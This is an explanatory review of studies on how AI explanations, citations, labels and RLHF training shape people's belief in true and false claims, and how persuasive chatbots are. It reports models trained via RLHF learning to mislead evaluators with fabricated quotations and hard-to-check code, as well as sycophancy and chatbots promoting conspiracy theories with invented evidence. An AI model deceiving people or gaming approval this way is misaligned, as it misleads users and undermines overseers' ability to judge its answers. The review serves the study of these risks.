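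The researchers also classified each explanation as logically valid or invalid. An explanation is valid if its truth would guarantee that the verdict is true. Suppose an assistant says ibuprofen is safe with warfarin because ibuprofen leaves the body within a day and any drug that does so is safe with warfarin. This argument is valid but has a false premise. If the assistant instead said ibuprofen is safe with warfarin because millions of people buy it, the premise would be true but the argument invalid, since a popular drug can still interact with warfarin.

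When the system defended false headlines, people believed them 0.35 points less if the explanation was logically invalid. That drop is about as large as the average increase in belief from deceptive explanations, so people weren't responding only to the presence of a reason. But invalid explanations were not measurably less effective than valid ones at making people doubt true headlines. The estimate pointed the other way, though this could easily be chance (p = 0.13). Danry and colleagues conclude that teaching people logic could help protect them. It might help with bad arguments like the one about ibuprofen's popularity, because readers can spot the flaw without consulting another source, but it would not help with a valid argument from a false premise, which they have to check elsewhere.

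People who reported more trust in the AI were more easily misled by bare verdicts, but the researchers found no sign that trust increased the additional effect of explanations. This fits the difference between Paula and Tom, since a person given a bare verdict can only defer to it, while an explanation can persuade someone who has no particular trust in the system. However, failing to find an effect is weak evidence that none exists, and the researchers measured trust after the task.

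Neither cognitive reflection nor self-rated knowledge of the topic seemed to protect people from deceptive explanations. Scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which had predicted skill at spotting fake news in earlier research, made no detectable difference. People who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a headline's topic believed false headlines slightly more after a deceptive explanation. Danry and colleagues suspect these people were overconfident. Alternatively, the explanation itself may have made people feel knowledgeable, since they rated their knowledge after judging the headline.

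### Citations

A link or a quotation can raise belief in an answer even if nobody checks it, because it suggests that the assistant consulted a source and that someone could discover if the answer were wrong. But an AI model can invent a quotation, so these signs are only as reliable as the assistant.

Yazan and colleagues couldn't measure the effect of a citation's mere presence because their chatbot linked to sources in every answer. Measuring it would require showing some people an answer with links and others the same answer without them, for both right and wrong answers.

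*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which apparent evidence seems to have persuaded an evaluator. An AI model defended a wrong answer about open-access publishing with quotations full of economic statistics, which the researchers describe as fabricated. The evaluator agreed with the model, explaining that the statement and statistics showed that the answer was correct. The evaluator had the relevant passage and could have looked for the quotations there, but had only three minutes. We can't tell from one example how much the quotations contributed, because the RLHF-trained model's arguments also differed from the original model's in other ways.

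### A label that an AI wrote it

Labeling a text "AI-generated" could make people doubt it if they think AI is unreliable, or believe it more if they think AI is expert. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave people AI-written arguments about policies such as paying salaries to college athletes. They randomly told participants that the author was an AI, that it was a human, or nothing about the author. The arguments moved people's views by an average of 9.74 percentage points. The labels did not significantly affect this change, how accurate people thought the argument was, or whether they intended to share it, although more than nine in ten people believed the labels.

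*Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment with 1,601 Americans, in which labels credited messages to either a human expert or an expert AI model trained in US policy. Older people reacted more negatively to the AI label than to the human one. Because the AI label presented the model as an expert, a plain "AI-generated" label might have made people more doubtful. The topics were matters of opinion, so the experiment can't show whether a label helps people reject false claims.

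Other studies of labels have found different results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as written by an AI rather than a human, especially a human expert. In another experiment, people thought an AI adviser was less competent but were just as willing to use its advice. Part of the difference may come from what was measured. Gallegos and colleagues measured whether people changed their minds, which someone can do because of an argument she calls unpersuasive.

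### How training can favour convincing answers

Developers partly choose these features when they train a model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their judgements. Training then adjusts the first model so that its answers score higher with the reward model. Because the scores are based on what people approve of, a model can raise them by being right more often or by being more convincing when it is wrong.

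The formula for a person's discrimination shows how these compare. If a model is right with probability p, and judges approve a share H of its right answers and F of its wrong ones, they approve

p × H + (1 − p) × F

of its answers overall. Suppose the model is right half the time, and judges approve 70% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Their approval rate is 55%. To raise it to 60%, the model could become right 67% of the time, or it could make its wrong answers convincing enough for judges to approve 50% of them. The second change may be much easier. Each extra point of accuracy earns only H − F points of approval, or 0.3 here, so training rewards accuracy only as far as the judges can recognise it. With judges who approved 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, the same five-point rise would require an increase in accuracy of less than six points.

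For a similar reason, training might produce sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. A model earns approval by agreeing with a judge's false belief. Wen and colleagues cite research from 2023 in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, sycophantic or wordy. They also cite a model that learned to write long, lower-quality answers after being trained with a reward model based on votes from a question-and-answer website.

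Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF would teach models to mislead people without anyone intending it. They trained small models, of about seven billion parameters, on two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, who had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked, and could write and run their own tests.

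After training, the models were barely more accurate, but people approved more of their answers. In the reading task, approval rose by 6.0 percentage points with a task-specific reward model and by 9.4 points with a general one. In programming, it rose by 14.3 points. The table compares the judges' performance before and after the training.

| Task and reward | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers accepted |
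|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The paper's abstract gives the rise in accepted wrong answers as 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming, but these figures are percentage points. In relative terms, judges accepted about 60% more wrong answers in each case. In the first row, they did worse than chance after the training.

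The readers and programmers didn't seem to be trying less hard when they checked the trained model's answers. The readers used their full three minutes either way, and the programmers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. Wen and colleagues examined the answers and found that before training, the reading model often contradicted itself when arguing for a wrong answer, for example by starting with option A and ending with option B. After training, its arguments were more consistent, its invented evidence more relevant and its fallacies subtler.

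In programming, training made the wrong programs harder to read. Judges could find the mistake in a clearly organised program, but with a tangled one they relied on a few simple tests, which it often passed. One trained program passed all of its judge's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's, while the original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%. Clear writing therefore doesn't always make a wrong answer more convincing, because it can also help readers find the errors.

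### The dispute over Wen and colleagues' training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that much of this effect came from faults in the training. They found that in about 86% to 88% of cases, the code had cut off the passage too early for the reading model to work out the right answer. The reward model didn't receive the passage at all, so it couldn't check whether answers were correct and could only score how good the arguments sounded. In the formula's terms, its H − F was close to zero, so becoming more accurate would barely have raised the trained model's reward.

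Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment that used the general reward model. They used a newer model, Llama 3.1, and gave both models the whole passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. When they reintroduced the missing-text problems but kept the newer model, accuracy hardly improved, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They tested only this setting and didn't repeat the study with human judges. For the programming experiment, they found that the experiment's code had truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but they didn't rerun the training.

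Wen and colleagues' reply appears in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They say that popular training software commonly cuts off long texts, and that they withheld the passage to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document. That is a realistic worry about human judges, but their paper presented the training as standard practice and didn't mention the missing passages, so the critics are right that it can't show what ordinary RLHF does.

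The dispute leaves the judges' results largely intact. Human judges accepted many more wrong answers from the trained models, however those models came to write them. Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether their answers were correct, and these became more accurate and misled people far less often when wrong. Both sides' experiments therefore suggest that a model learns to be right if its reward depends on it, but otherwise learns other ways to win approval.

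Chandna and colleagues accept the general risk and say that optimising for user feedback has already led production systems to mislead people. They distinguish user feedback from feedback by paid annotators. Developers can give annotators time, sources and instructions, while a user who clicks a thumbs-up may simply like the answer. None of these experiments used a frontier model, so they don't show how large the effect is in current assistants. In the formula, a more accurate model gains less from making its errors convincing, because it makes fewer of them. But its remaining errors may be the ones judges find hardest to recognise.

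### When a feature is evidence of truth

Some features that raise belief in an answer should raise it, because they are evidence that the answer is right. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions about medicines. It says it is sure of 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and not sure of the other 50, of which 20 are right. A user who accepts only the sure answers accepts 45 of the 65 right answers (69%) and five of the 35 wrong ones (14%). Her discrimination is the difference between these rates, 55 points, and she can achieve it without knowing anything about medicine. The assistant is nearly five times as likely to say it is sure when its answer is right as when it is wrong, so the word "sure" is evidence in Goldman's sense. If the assistant said it was sure every time, the word would not help her distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

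To be informative, an assistant's confidence has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Good calibration doesn't guarantee this, because an assistant that was right 65% of the time would be well calibrated if it always said it was 65% sure. A somewhat overconfident assistant can still be informative. The models in Steyvers and colleagues' multiple-choice experiments were overconfident, but their internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better than readers did.

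Other features can also be evidence that an answer is right, depending on the assistant. Consistency was a useful sign with Wen and colleagues' original reading model because its arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves. Training made those arguments consistent too, so consistency became less useful. A citation is evidence if the assistant adds one mainly when a source supports the claim, and an explanation is evidence if it is harder to construct for a wrong answer. An "AI-generated" label can help someone who knows how accurate such systems are on the subject. Warmth isn't evidence, because an assistant is no friendlier when it is confident in an answer. Greater length didn't help people spot errors in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments.

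When an assistant says it isn't sure, it gives the user a reason to check. Someone who normally takes the assistant's word might read the medicine's leaflet if the assistant said it wasn't sure whether ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin.

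## Persuading people of true and false claims

If AI systems persuade people by giving them good reasons, they should persuade better when they argue for the truth, because true claims usually have more evidence behind them. A persuader who succeeds more often with true claims than with false ones has a truth advantage. A large truth advantage would partly protect people who check nothing, because fewer of them would come to believe false claims. Without one, people who rely on argument alone will tend to believe whatever the system argues for.

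The advantage of true claims over false ones can come from the persuader or the listener. An honest persuader has less to say for a false claim, and a listener may notice a weak step or a fact that doesn't fit. If the persuader invents evidence, it has plenty to say for a false claim too, and the outcome depends on how much the listener notices.

### A quiz with paid persuaders

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, had 888 people take a quiz of ten two-choice questions on trivia, illusions and forecasts. Some people worked alone, and the rest chatted by text with a partner, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the partner to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for right answers, and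 human partners earned money when quiz takers chose the answers they had argued for. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and that its input "may or may not be helpful". They were not allowed to search the web.

| Persuader | Accuracy when it argued for the right answer | Accuracy when it argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
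| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |

Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 88.6% of the time when it was right and 45.7% of the time when it was wrong. (The first figure should equal the 82.4% in the table. The forecasting questions may explain the difference, since nobody knew their answers during the quiz.) Nearly all of this 43-point advantage for right answers could have come from what people already knew. People working alone got 70.2% of the questions right, so a persuader with no influence would have seemed to succeed 70.2% of the time with right answers and 29.8% of the time with wrong ones, a gap of about 40 points.

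Changes in accuracy are more informative, and by this measure neither Claude nor the human persuaders were more effective when arguing for the truth. Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for right answers and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued for wrong ones. The human persuaders changed it by 7.8 points in each direction.

But truthful persuaders could correct only the 29.8% of answers that would have been wrong without them, while deceptive persuaders could spoil the other 70.2%. If persuaders only ever moved people towards the answers they argued for, Claude corrected about 41% of the answers that would have been wrong and spoiled about 22% of those that would have been right. The human persuaders corrected about 26% and spoiled about 11%. By this measure, both Claude and the humans were roughly twice as effective when arguing for the right answer.

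Even that doesn't show that people recognised better arguments. People who would have answered wrongly may have been guessing, and so been easy to persuade, while many who would have answered correctly knew the answer. A fairer test would use people who are as unsure about the true claims as they are about the false ones.

A second quiz used DeepSeek v3 as the persuader and replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. The results were similar. Accuracy started at 75.3%, and DeepSeek raised it by 8.3 percentage points when it argued for right answers and lowered it by 17.5 points when it argued for wrong ones.

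Liu and colleagues also found some evidence that people noticed bad arguments. Claude began the first quiz about 13 points more successful than the human persuaders and lost about one point with each question. Its success fell by 1.6 points per question when it argued for wrong answers, but by only 0.45 points when it argued for right ones, a decline that could have been chance. After people had stayed at least 80% confident of a right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, their rate of agreement with it dropped from 72.6% to 60.5%. There was almost no such drop with human persuaders. Knowledgeable people are more likely to have had this experience, so the drop may partly reflect their knowledge. Still, the pattern suggests that some people used questions they could answer to judge how far to trust Claude on the others.

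### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello et al., 2024) reported that conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a wide range of conspiracy theories, and that the effect was still detectable two months later. The model argued only against the theories, so the study couldn't show whether it would have been as persuasive arguing for them. Many readers nevertheless took the result as good news about the power of evidence.

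*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* reports four later experiments in which some of the same researchers tested persuasion in both directions. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people whose rating was between 25 and 75, which largely avoids the quiz's problem of comparing people who know an answer with people who don't. They randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued for or against the theory. In three of the experiments, they explicitly allowed the chatbot to invent evidence. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false and 2% as true.

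One participant was 49% confident that the government uses aircraft trails to control people's behaviour before talking to GPT-4o. GPT-4o supported the theory with fabricated evidence, and the participant's confidence rose to 99%. It fell to 10% after another conversation in which GPT-4o rebutted the false claims.

Most people's beliefs changed much less than that. The table shows the average changes in belief and the share of supporting claims that the fact-checking system rated false when the chatbot promoted a theory.

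| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for | Fall in belief when arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only true claims | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

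When GPT-4o was free to lie, it was not detectably better at persuading people of true claims than of false ones. In the first experiment, promoting the theory changed belief by 1.5 points more than debunking it did, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 4, which rules out a large advantage for debunking. In the fourth experiment, which used newer models, the last three in the table raised belief by an average of about 20 points and lowered it by about the same amount. Claude was better at promoting theories, and Gemini was better at debunking them.

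GPT-5.2, the other model in the fourth experiment, mostly wouldn't promote the theories when the researchers told it to. It argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in another 15.6%. Belief fell by 14.0 points on average. Users of such a model get some protection from falsehoods, but because of how the model behaves rather than their own ability to spot a bad argument.

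People in the first two experiments also thought the chatbots that promoted conspiracy theories argued slightly better. In the first, people rated the promoting chatbot's arguments 4.1 out of 5 and the debunking chatbot's 3.8, and those who talked to the promoting chatbot said they learned more new information. Trust in AI rose in both groups, but rose more among people the chatbot had misled. In a pooled analysis of all four experiments, however, the debunking chatbots got higher ratings, so it is uncertain which kind people rate higher. Either way, people did not give the dishonest chatbots poor ratings.

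### Requiring the persuader to tell the truth

In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Debunking worked about as well as before, but promoting a theory raised belief by 4.6 points, down from 11.9. The participants were about 11 years younger on average than those in the second experiment, but age probably doesn't explain the drop, since debunking had much the same effect in both groups.

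One reason for the fall was that GPT-4o didn't promote the theory in 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and often ended up arguing against it as it set out the facts. Belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in those conversations. The paper's discussion attributes most of the drop from 11.9 to 4.6 to this behaviour, but its figures suggest that slightly more than half came from weaker persuasion in the conversations where GPT-4o still promoted the theory. For the overall average to be a rise of 4.6 points, those remaining conversations must have raised belief by about 7.8.

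A rise of 7.8 points is still considerable for a chatbot that mostly told the truth. The researchers call its method paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. For instance, a chatbot could accurately describe a real government cover-up and then suggest that it makes a second one likely. As with the misleading argument about warfarin, a listener could check every claim and find nothing wrong. In all three GPT-4o experiments, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief in the theories, by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points.

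The instruction created a truth advantage by limiting what the chatbot could say, not by changing the listeners. True statements supported the false theories less well than invented ones did. People therefore responded, at least to some extent, to the quality of the chatbot's case, but they depended on the chatbot for the facts.

### Correction, large changes and sharing

After the conversations that promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that the chatbot had probably given them false information. A second chatbot then read the transcript and rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second, it fell by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below where it had started.

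This is encouraging, but the conditions were very favourable. The correction came immediately, participants learned that the first chatbot had been instructed to mislead them, and the second chatbot had the exact claims it needed to rebut. People misled outside a study would seldom have any of these advantages. Participants also had no more means of checking the correction than of checking the original claims, so their change of mind shows that a second argument can undo the effect of the first, but not that they had found out which was true.

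Very large changes of belief were more often towards the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of the people in debunking conversations moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% in conversations that promoted a theory, and the fourth experiment showed the same tendency. The researchers suggest that truth may have an advantage in producing big changes of mind. But the scale could explain some of the difference. The average starting belief was 55, and anyone who started above 60 could fall by 40 points but couldn't rise by that much, so more people had room for a large fall than for a large rise.

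The difference was much clearer in what people would say publicly. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. Debunking cut the share of people who would probably post in favour of the theory by 23.9 percentage points and raised the share who would probably post against it by 22.2. When Claude and Grok promoted a theory, each raised the share who would probably post in favour by less than nine points, and both increases just missed statistical significance. When the models did as the researchers asked, debunking shifted people's posts about three times as much as promoting did.

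This could mean that people are more careful about truth when others will read what they write. The researchers mention that sharing false content harms a person's reputation. But a person can avoid posting about a conspiracy theory because it sounds embarrassing, even if she has no idea whether it is true. Debunking had a larger effect on posting even among people whose private belief hadn't moved in the chatbot's direction, so something other than belief was influencing what they would share.

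### The number of claims in a conversation

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) examined what makes AI arguments persuasive, if not their truth, using conversations between 76,977 people in the United Kingdom and 19 language models. The models argued for positions on 707 political issues, and people rated their agreement from 0 to 100. Political positions usually aren't simply true or false, so the study can't directly measure whether true positions persuade people more than false ones. But the researchers could count the factual claims in each argument and check their accuracy.

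The models received one of eight instructions, assigned at random. The most basic was only to be as persuasive as possible, and others were to tell stories or appeal to people's moral values. The most successful instruction, to provide facts and evidence, moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic one. Instructions that led models to make more claims also tended to make them more persuasive, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion. Across all conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness.

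When Hackenburg and colleagues told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, it made more claims, but the extra claims were often wrong. It made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate. Under the other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. If we round these counts to 25 and 10, a person heard about 16 accurate and 9 inaccurate claims under the fact-heavy instructions, compared with about 8 and 2 under the others.

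The same thing happened when the researchers had a second model pick the most persuasive of at least 12 replies at each turn. In open models, this method increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Nobody had asked for falsehoods, but the method rewarded whatever changed people's minds, much as approval did in the RLHF experiments.

Hackenburg and colleagues found little sign that false claims were what made the models persuasive. Once they controlled for the total number of claims, models that made more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive. Telling one model to make up information didn't make it more persuasive either, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The results fit the idea that false claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and that models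 make more mistakes when they try to produce many claims quickly.

Telling a model to use information doesn't always make it more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested this instruction in an experiment with 12,988 people. On immigration, models told to use information increased support for the policy by 19.6 percentage points, compared with 21.0 for models simply told to persuade. On the minimum wage, the increases were 13.9 and 13.3 points. GPT-4.1 did clearly worse with the information instruction, at 12.7 points compared with 17.1 across the two issues. A model that already argues with facts may gain little from being told to, and the instruction could make its messages harder to follow.

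### AI against expert persuaders

The amount of information also seems to explain much of AI's advantage over skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of four experiments, persuaders argued for one of ten UK policies, and the people they talked to rated their agreement from 0 to 100. A control group talked to an AI about something unrelated.

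To find good human persuaders, the researchers ran a tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited the best tenth. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The debaters helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them spent eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

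| Persuader | Shift in opinion compared with control |
|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

No individual was reliably better than the AI. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21p, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity raised it by 7p.

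The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once. To test whether this mattered, the researchers made the AI write replies of about 55 words and wait about 92 seconds before sending them. Its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared (estimated difference 0.0 points, confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). People also rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less. Their sense that it understood them fell too, but only by about half as much.

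The limits on speed and length cut the AI's factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. However, the experiment changed speed and length together, so it can't show which mattered more. The number of claims also can't fully explain persuasiveness. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation for the debaters, a 54% increase, which implies that they ended up making only four or five. The slowed AI made more than twice as many and was no more persuasive, so each of the debaters' claims seems to have been more persuasive.

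The comparison also weakens the explanation that AI is more persuasive because its wording is more confident. In the quiz experiment, Claude used more words such as "completely" and "totally" than the human persuaders did. Liu and colleagues estimated that this accounted for about 1.5 points of its advantage. In the comparison with experts, the AI used fewer such words than people did and was still much more persuasive.

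### Evidence or the appearance of evidence

A hopeful reading of these results is that people change their minds because they hear evidence, and AI persuades well because it has more evidence to draw on. A more worrying reading is that people respond to the appearance of evidence, such as specific figures, named studies and a reply to every objection, and can't tell whether any of the evidence is real.

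Several findings suggest that true claims have some advantage in persuasion. In the largest study, facts persuaded people more than stories or moral appeals did. GPT-4o was much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories when it had to stick to true claims. Claude became less successful at persuading people of wrong answers as the quiz went on, and Jones and colleagues found a limited advantage for the truth in repeated conversations about reasoning questions.

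The worrying reading has stronger direct evidence. In the comparison with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people whether their partner had lied or made things up. The answers were almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate, with a correlation of 0.05. People felt they had learned a lot from inaccurate claims, just as they did from accurate ones. The total number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, explaining 89% of the variation compared with 75%. If people had been filtering out the false claims, the number of accurate claims should have been the better predictor.

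Some of the persuasion may not depend on the content of the claims. In the conspiracy experiments, people who already trusted AI moved further in whichever direction the chatbot argued, which looks partly like deference. A long list of facts may also have been persuasive simply because it was long.

Petty and Cacioppo expected beliefs formed through careful thought to last longer, but the follow-up results don't show whether the AI's messages encouraged such thought. Five to ten months after the first three expert experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the AI's effect didn't fade faster than the human one, as it might have if its rapid messages had discouraged careful thought. But the human estimate is too uncertain for a useful comparison, and most of both effects had disappeared.

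The most plausible account draws on each reading. People judge, imperfectly, whether the facts they hear support the conclusion, but they take most of those facts on trust. This fits Danry and colleagues' finding that invalid explanations did less to promote belief in false headlines. It would also explain why lies worked so well in conversations about conspiracy theories, where few people know the details, and why people resisted some lies in a quiz, where they knew many of the answers.

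An experiment could test this by having an AI argue for conclusions on unfamiliar subjects, using the same number of claims and the same style each time. One group would hear true claims that support the conclusion, a second would hear invented claims that would support it if true, and a third would hear true claims irrelevant to it. The table shows the kind of result each account predicts, using made-up numbers for the change in belief.

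| Account | True and relevant | Invented but relevant | True but irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| People recognise good evidence | 12 points | 4 points | 2 points |
| People judge relevance but trust the facts | 12 points | 12 points | 2 points |
| People respond to the appearance of evidence | 12 points | 12 points | 12 points |

None of the experiments above varied truth and relevance separately while holding the number of claims fixed. An experiment that did so would need invented facts as plausible as the true ones, or people could reject them for sounding odd. Researchers would also need to ask participants beforehand what they knew about the subject. If the middle account is right, giving some participants a reliable source to check each claim against should make the invented facts less persuasive to those who read it, but barely change the effect of the true, relevant facts.

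## Repeated use and feedback

Most people use the same assistant many times, so they have a chance to learn how much to trust it. In most of the persuasion experiments, participants used the system only once and got no feedback during the session on whether its claims were true. If experience taught people when an assistant is wrong, those experiments would overstate the danger that users will accept false claims.

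### Judging an adviser without the answers

Psychologists first studied this kind of learning with human advisers, asking people for an answer before and after they heard the advice. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people gave advice less weight than their own opinions. People also quickly formed opinions of advisers, who could probably lose a good reputation more easily than gain one.

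In one of Jones and colleagues' tasks, people guessed the dates of historical events and could tell good advisers from bad ones without ever learning the right dates. The researchers explain how this might work. An adviser who dates the US Constitution to 1450 obviously doesn't know, and neither does one who puts it somewhere between 1100 and 2020. But a person who half remembers the 1780s will be impressed by an adviser who says 1778.

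A person can also use her own confidence as a substitute for feedback. If she is certain of an answer, anyone who disagrees with her is probably wrong. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, proposed that people judge advisers this way, giving more weight to agreement and disagreement on the questions they feel sure about. Suppose a question has two options, a person is right with probability a, her adviser is right with probability b, and their errors are independent. They will then agree with probability

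a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

If a user is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, and her errors are independent of her advisers', she will agree with a 90% accurate adviser 82% of the time and with a 60% accurate one 58% of the time, so she can soon tell them apart. If she is right only 60% of the time, the figures are 58% and 52%. If she is guessing, she will agree with each adviser half the time, and so can't learn from agreement which one is more accurate.

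In their first experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung showed 46 people two boxes of about 200 dots each for 160 milliseconds and asked which box had more. Four virtual advisers with recorded voices differed in how often they were right and in how well their confidence matched their accuracy. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback. Both groups distinguished the better advisers from the worse ones.

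The method fails when the person and the adviser make the same mistakes. Pescetelli and Yeung found the distortions they had predicted in later experiments. This could be a serious problem with AI, because an assistant that has learned a popular misconception will seem most reliable to the users who share it. If the assistant also tends to tell users what they want to hear, their agreement with it is even weaker evidence of its accuracy.

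### Assistants that are always right or never right

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments on whether people learn how reliable an AI assistant is by talking to it. In the first, 123 psychology students answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. One asked whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone in a canoe drops a rock overboard (it falls). Each student then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, and the students saw the correct answer after each conversation.

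The fifth conversation tested how much the students trusted the assistant by then. The experimenters picked a question the student felt unsure about, and the assistant argued against her original answer. Its last piece of advice was therefore right for about half of the students, regardless of how accurate its earlier advice had been. The second experiment was the same, except that its 128 students never saw the correct answers.

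| Assistant's record in the first four conversations | Followed it in the fifth, with feedback | Followed it in the fifth, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Never right | 61% | 89% |

Students with feedback learned something, since they followed the always-right assistant much more often than the never-right one. But 61% still followed an assistant that had just been wrong four times out of four, well above the 40% or so who would have switched by chance. In the exit survey, these students rated its reliability only 2.5 out of 7. They also couldn't tell whether it had been making mistakes or following instructions to mislead them.

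The feedback didn't help students recognise which answers were wrong. In the fifth conversation of the first experiment, they followed 82% of the false answers and 76% of the true ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their accuracy on that question was 51% before the conversation and 47% after. Four rounds of feedback had shifted how readily they accepted answers (their criterion, c, in signal detection terms), but there is no sign that they could tell true answers from false ones (a d′ above zero).

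Without feedback, the assistant's record made no difference. This is partly because the design gave students very little evidence of how accurate the assistant was. Of the first four questions, each student had confidently answered two correctly and two incorrectly. An assistant that was always right agreed with her on the two she had right, and one that was never right agreed with her on the two she had wrong, so either way she saw two agreements and two disagreements. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that this could have prevented the kind of learning Pescetelli and Yeung had found.

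The experiment shows that students couldn't identify a consistently wrong assistant from its arguments alone. People may do better on subjects where they are usually right when they feel sure. The students did notice some difference between the assistants, but they didn't act on it. On a seven-point scale of how often the assistant had been wrong, they gave 3.0 to the one that was always right and 4.0 to each of the others.

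### Giving up a correct answer

In the third experiment, Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not, and to use an assistant that was either always right or never right in the first four rounds. The last round was a harder test of persuasion because it used the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). In that round, the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Some students had a conversation with it, while others saw only a one-line hint giving the supposedly correct answer.

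Every figure in the table is the share of students who gave up a correct answer for a false one.

| | Assistant had always been right | Assistant had never been right |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

Only about 3% would have switched by chance. The difference between 38% and 48% could be chance, so this experiment doesn't show that students without feedback adjusted to the assistant's record.

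The paper presents the 67% and 21% as evidence that feedback teaches people to trust helpful assistants more than unhelpful ones. It does, but here that trust also led students into an error. Feedback protected them from an assistant with a bad record but made them more vulnerable to one with a good record. When the assistant had a good record, 67% of students who had seen that record confirmed gave up their correct answer, compared with 38% of those who hadn't. With around 50 students in each group, this 29-point gap is unlikely to be chance. An assistant that is right 95% of the time will build the same kind of trust, and its users will still trust it in the 5% of cases where it is wrong.

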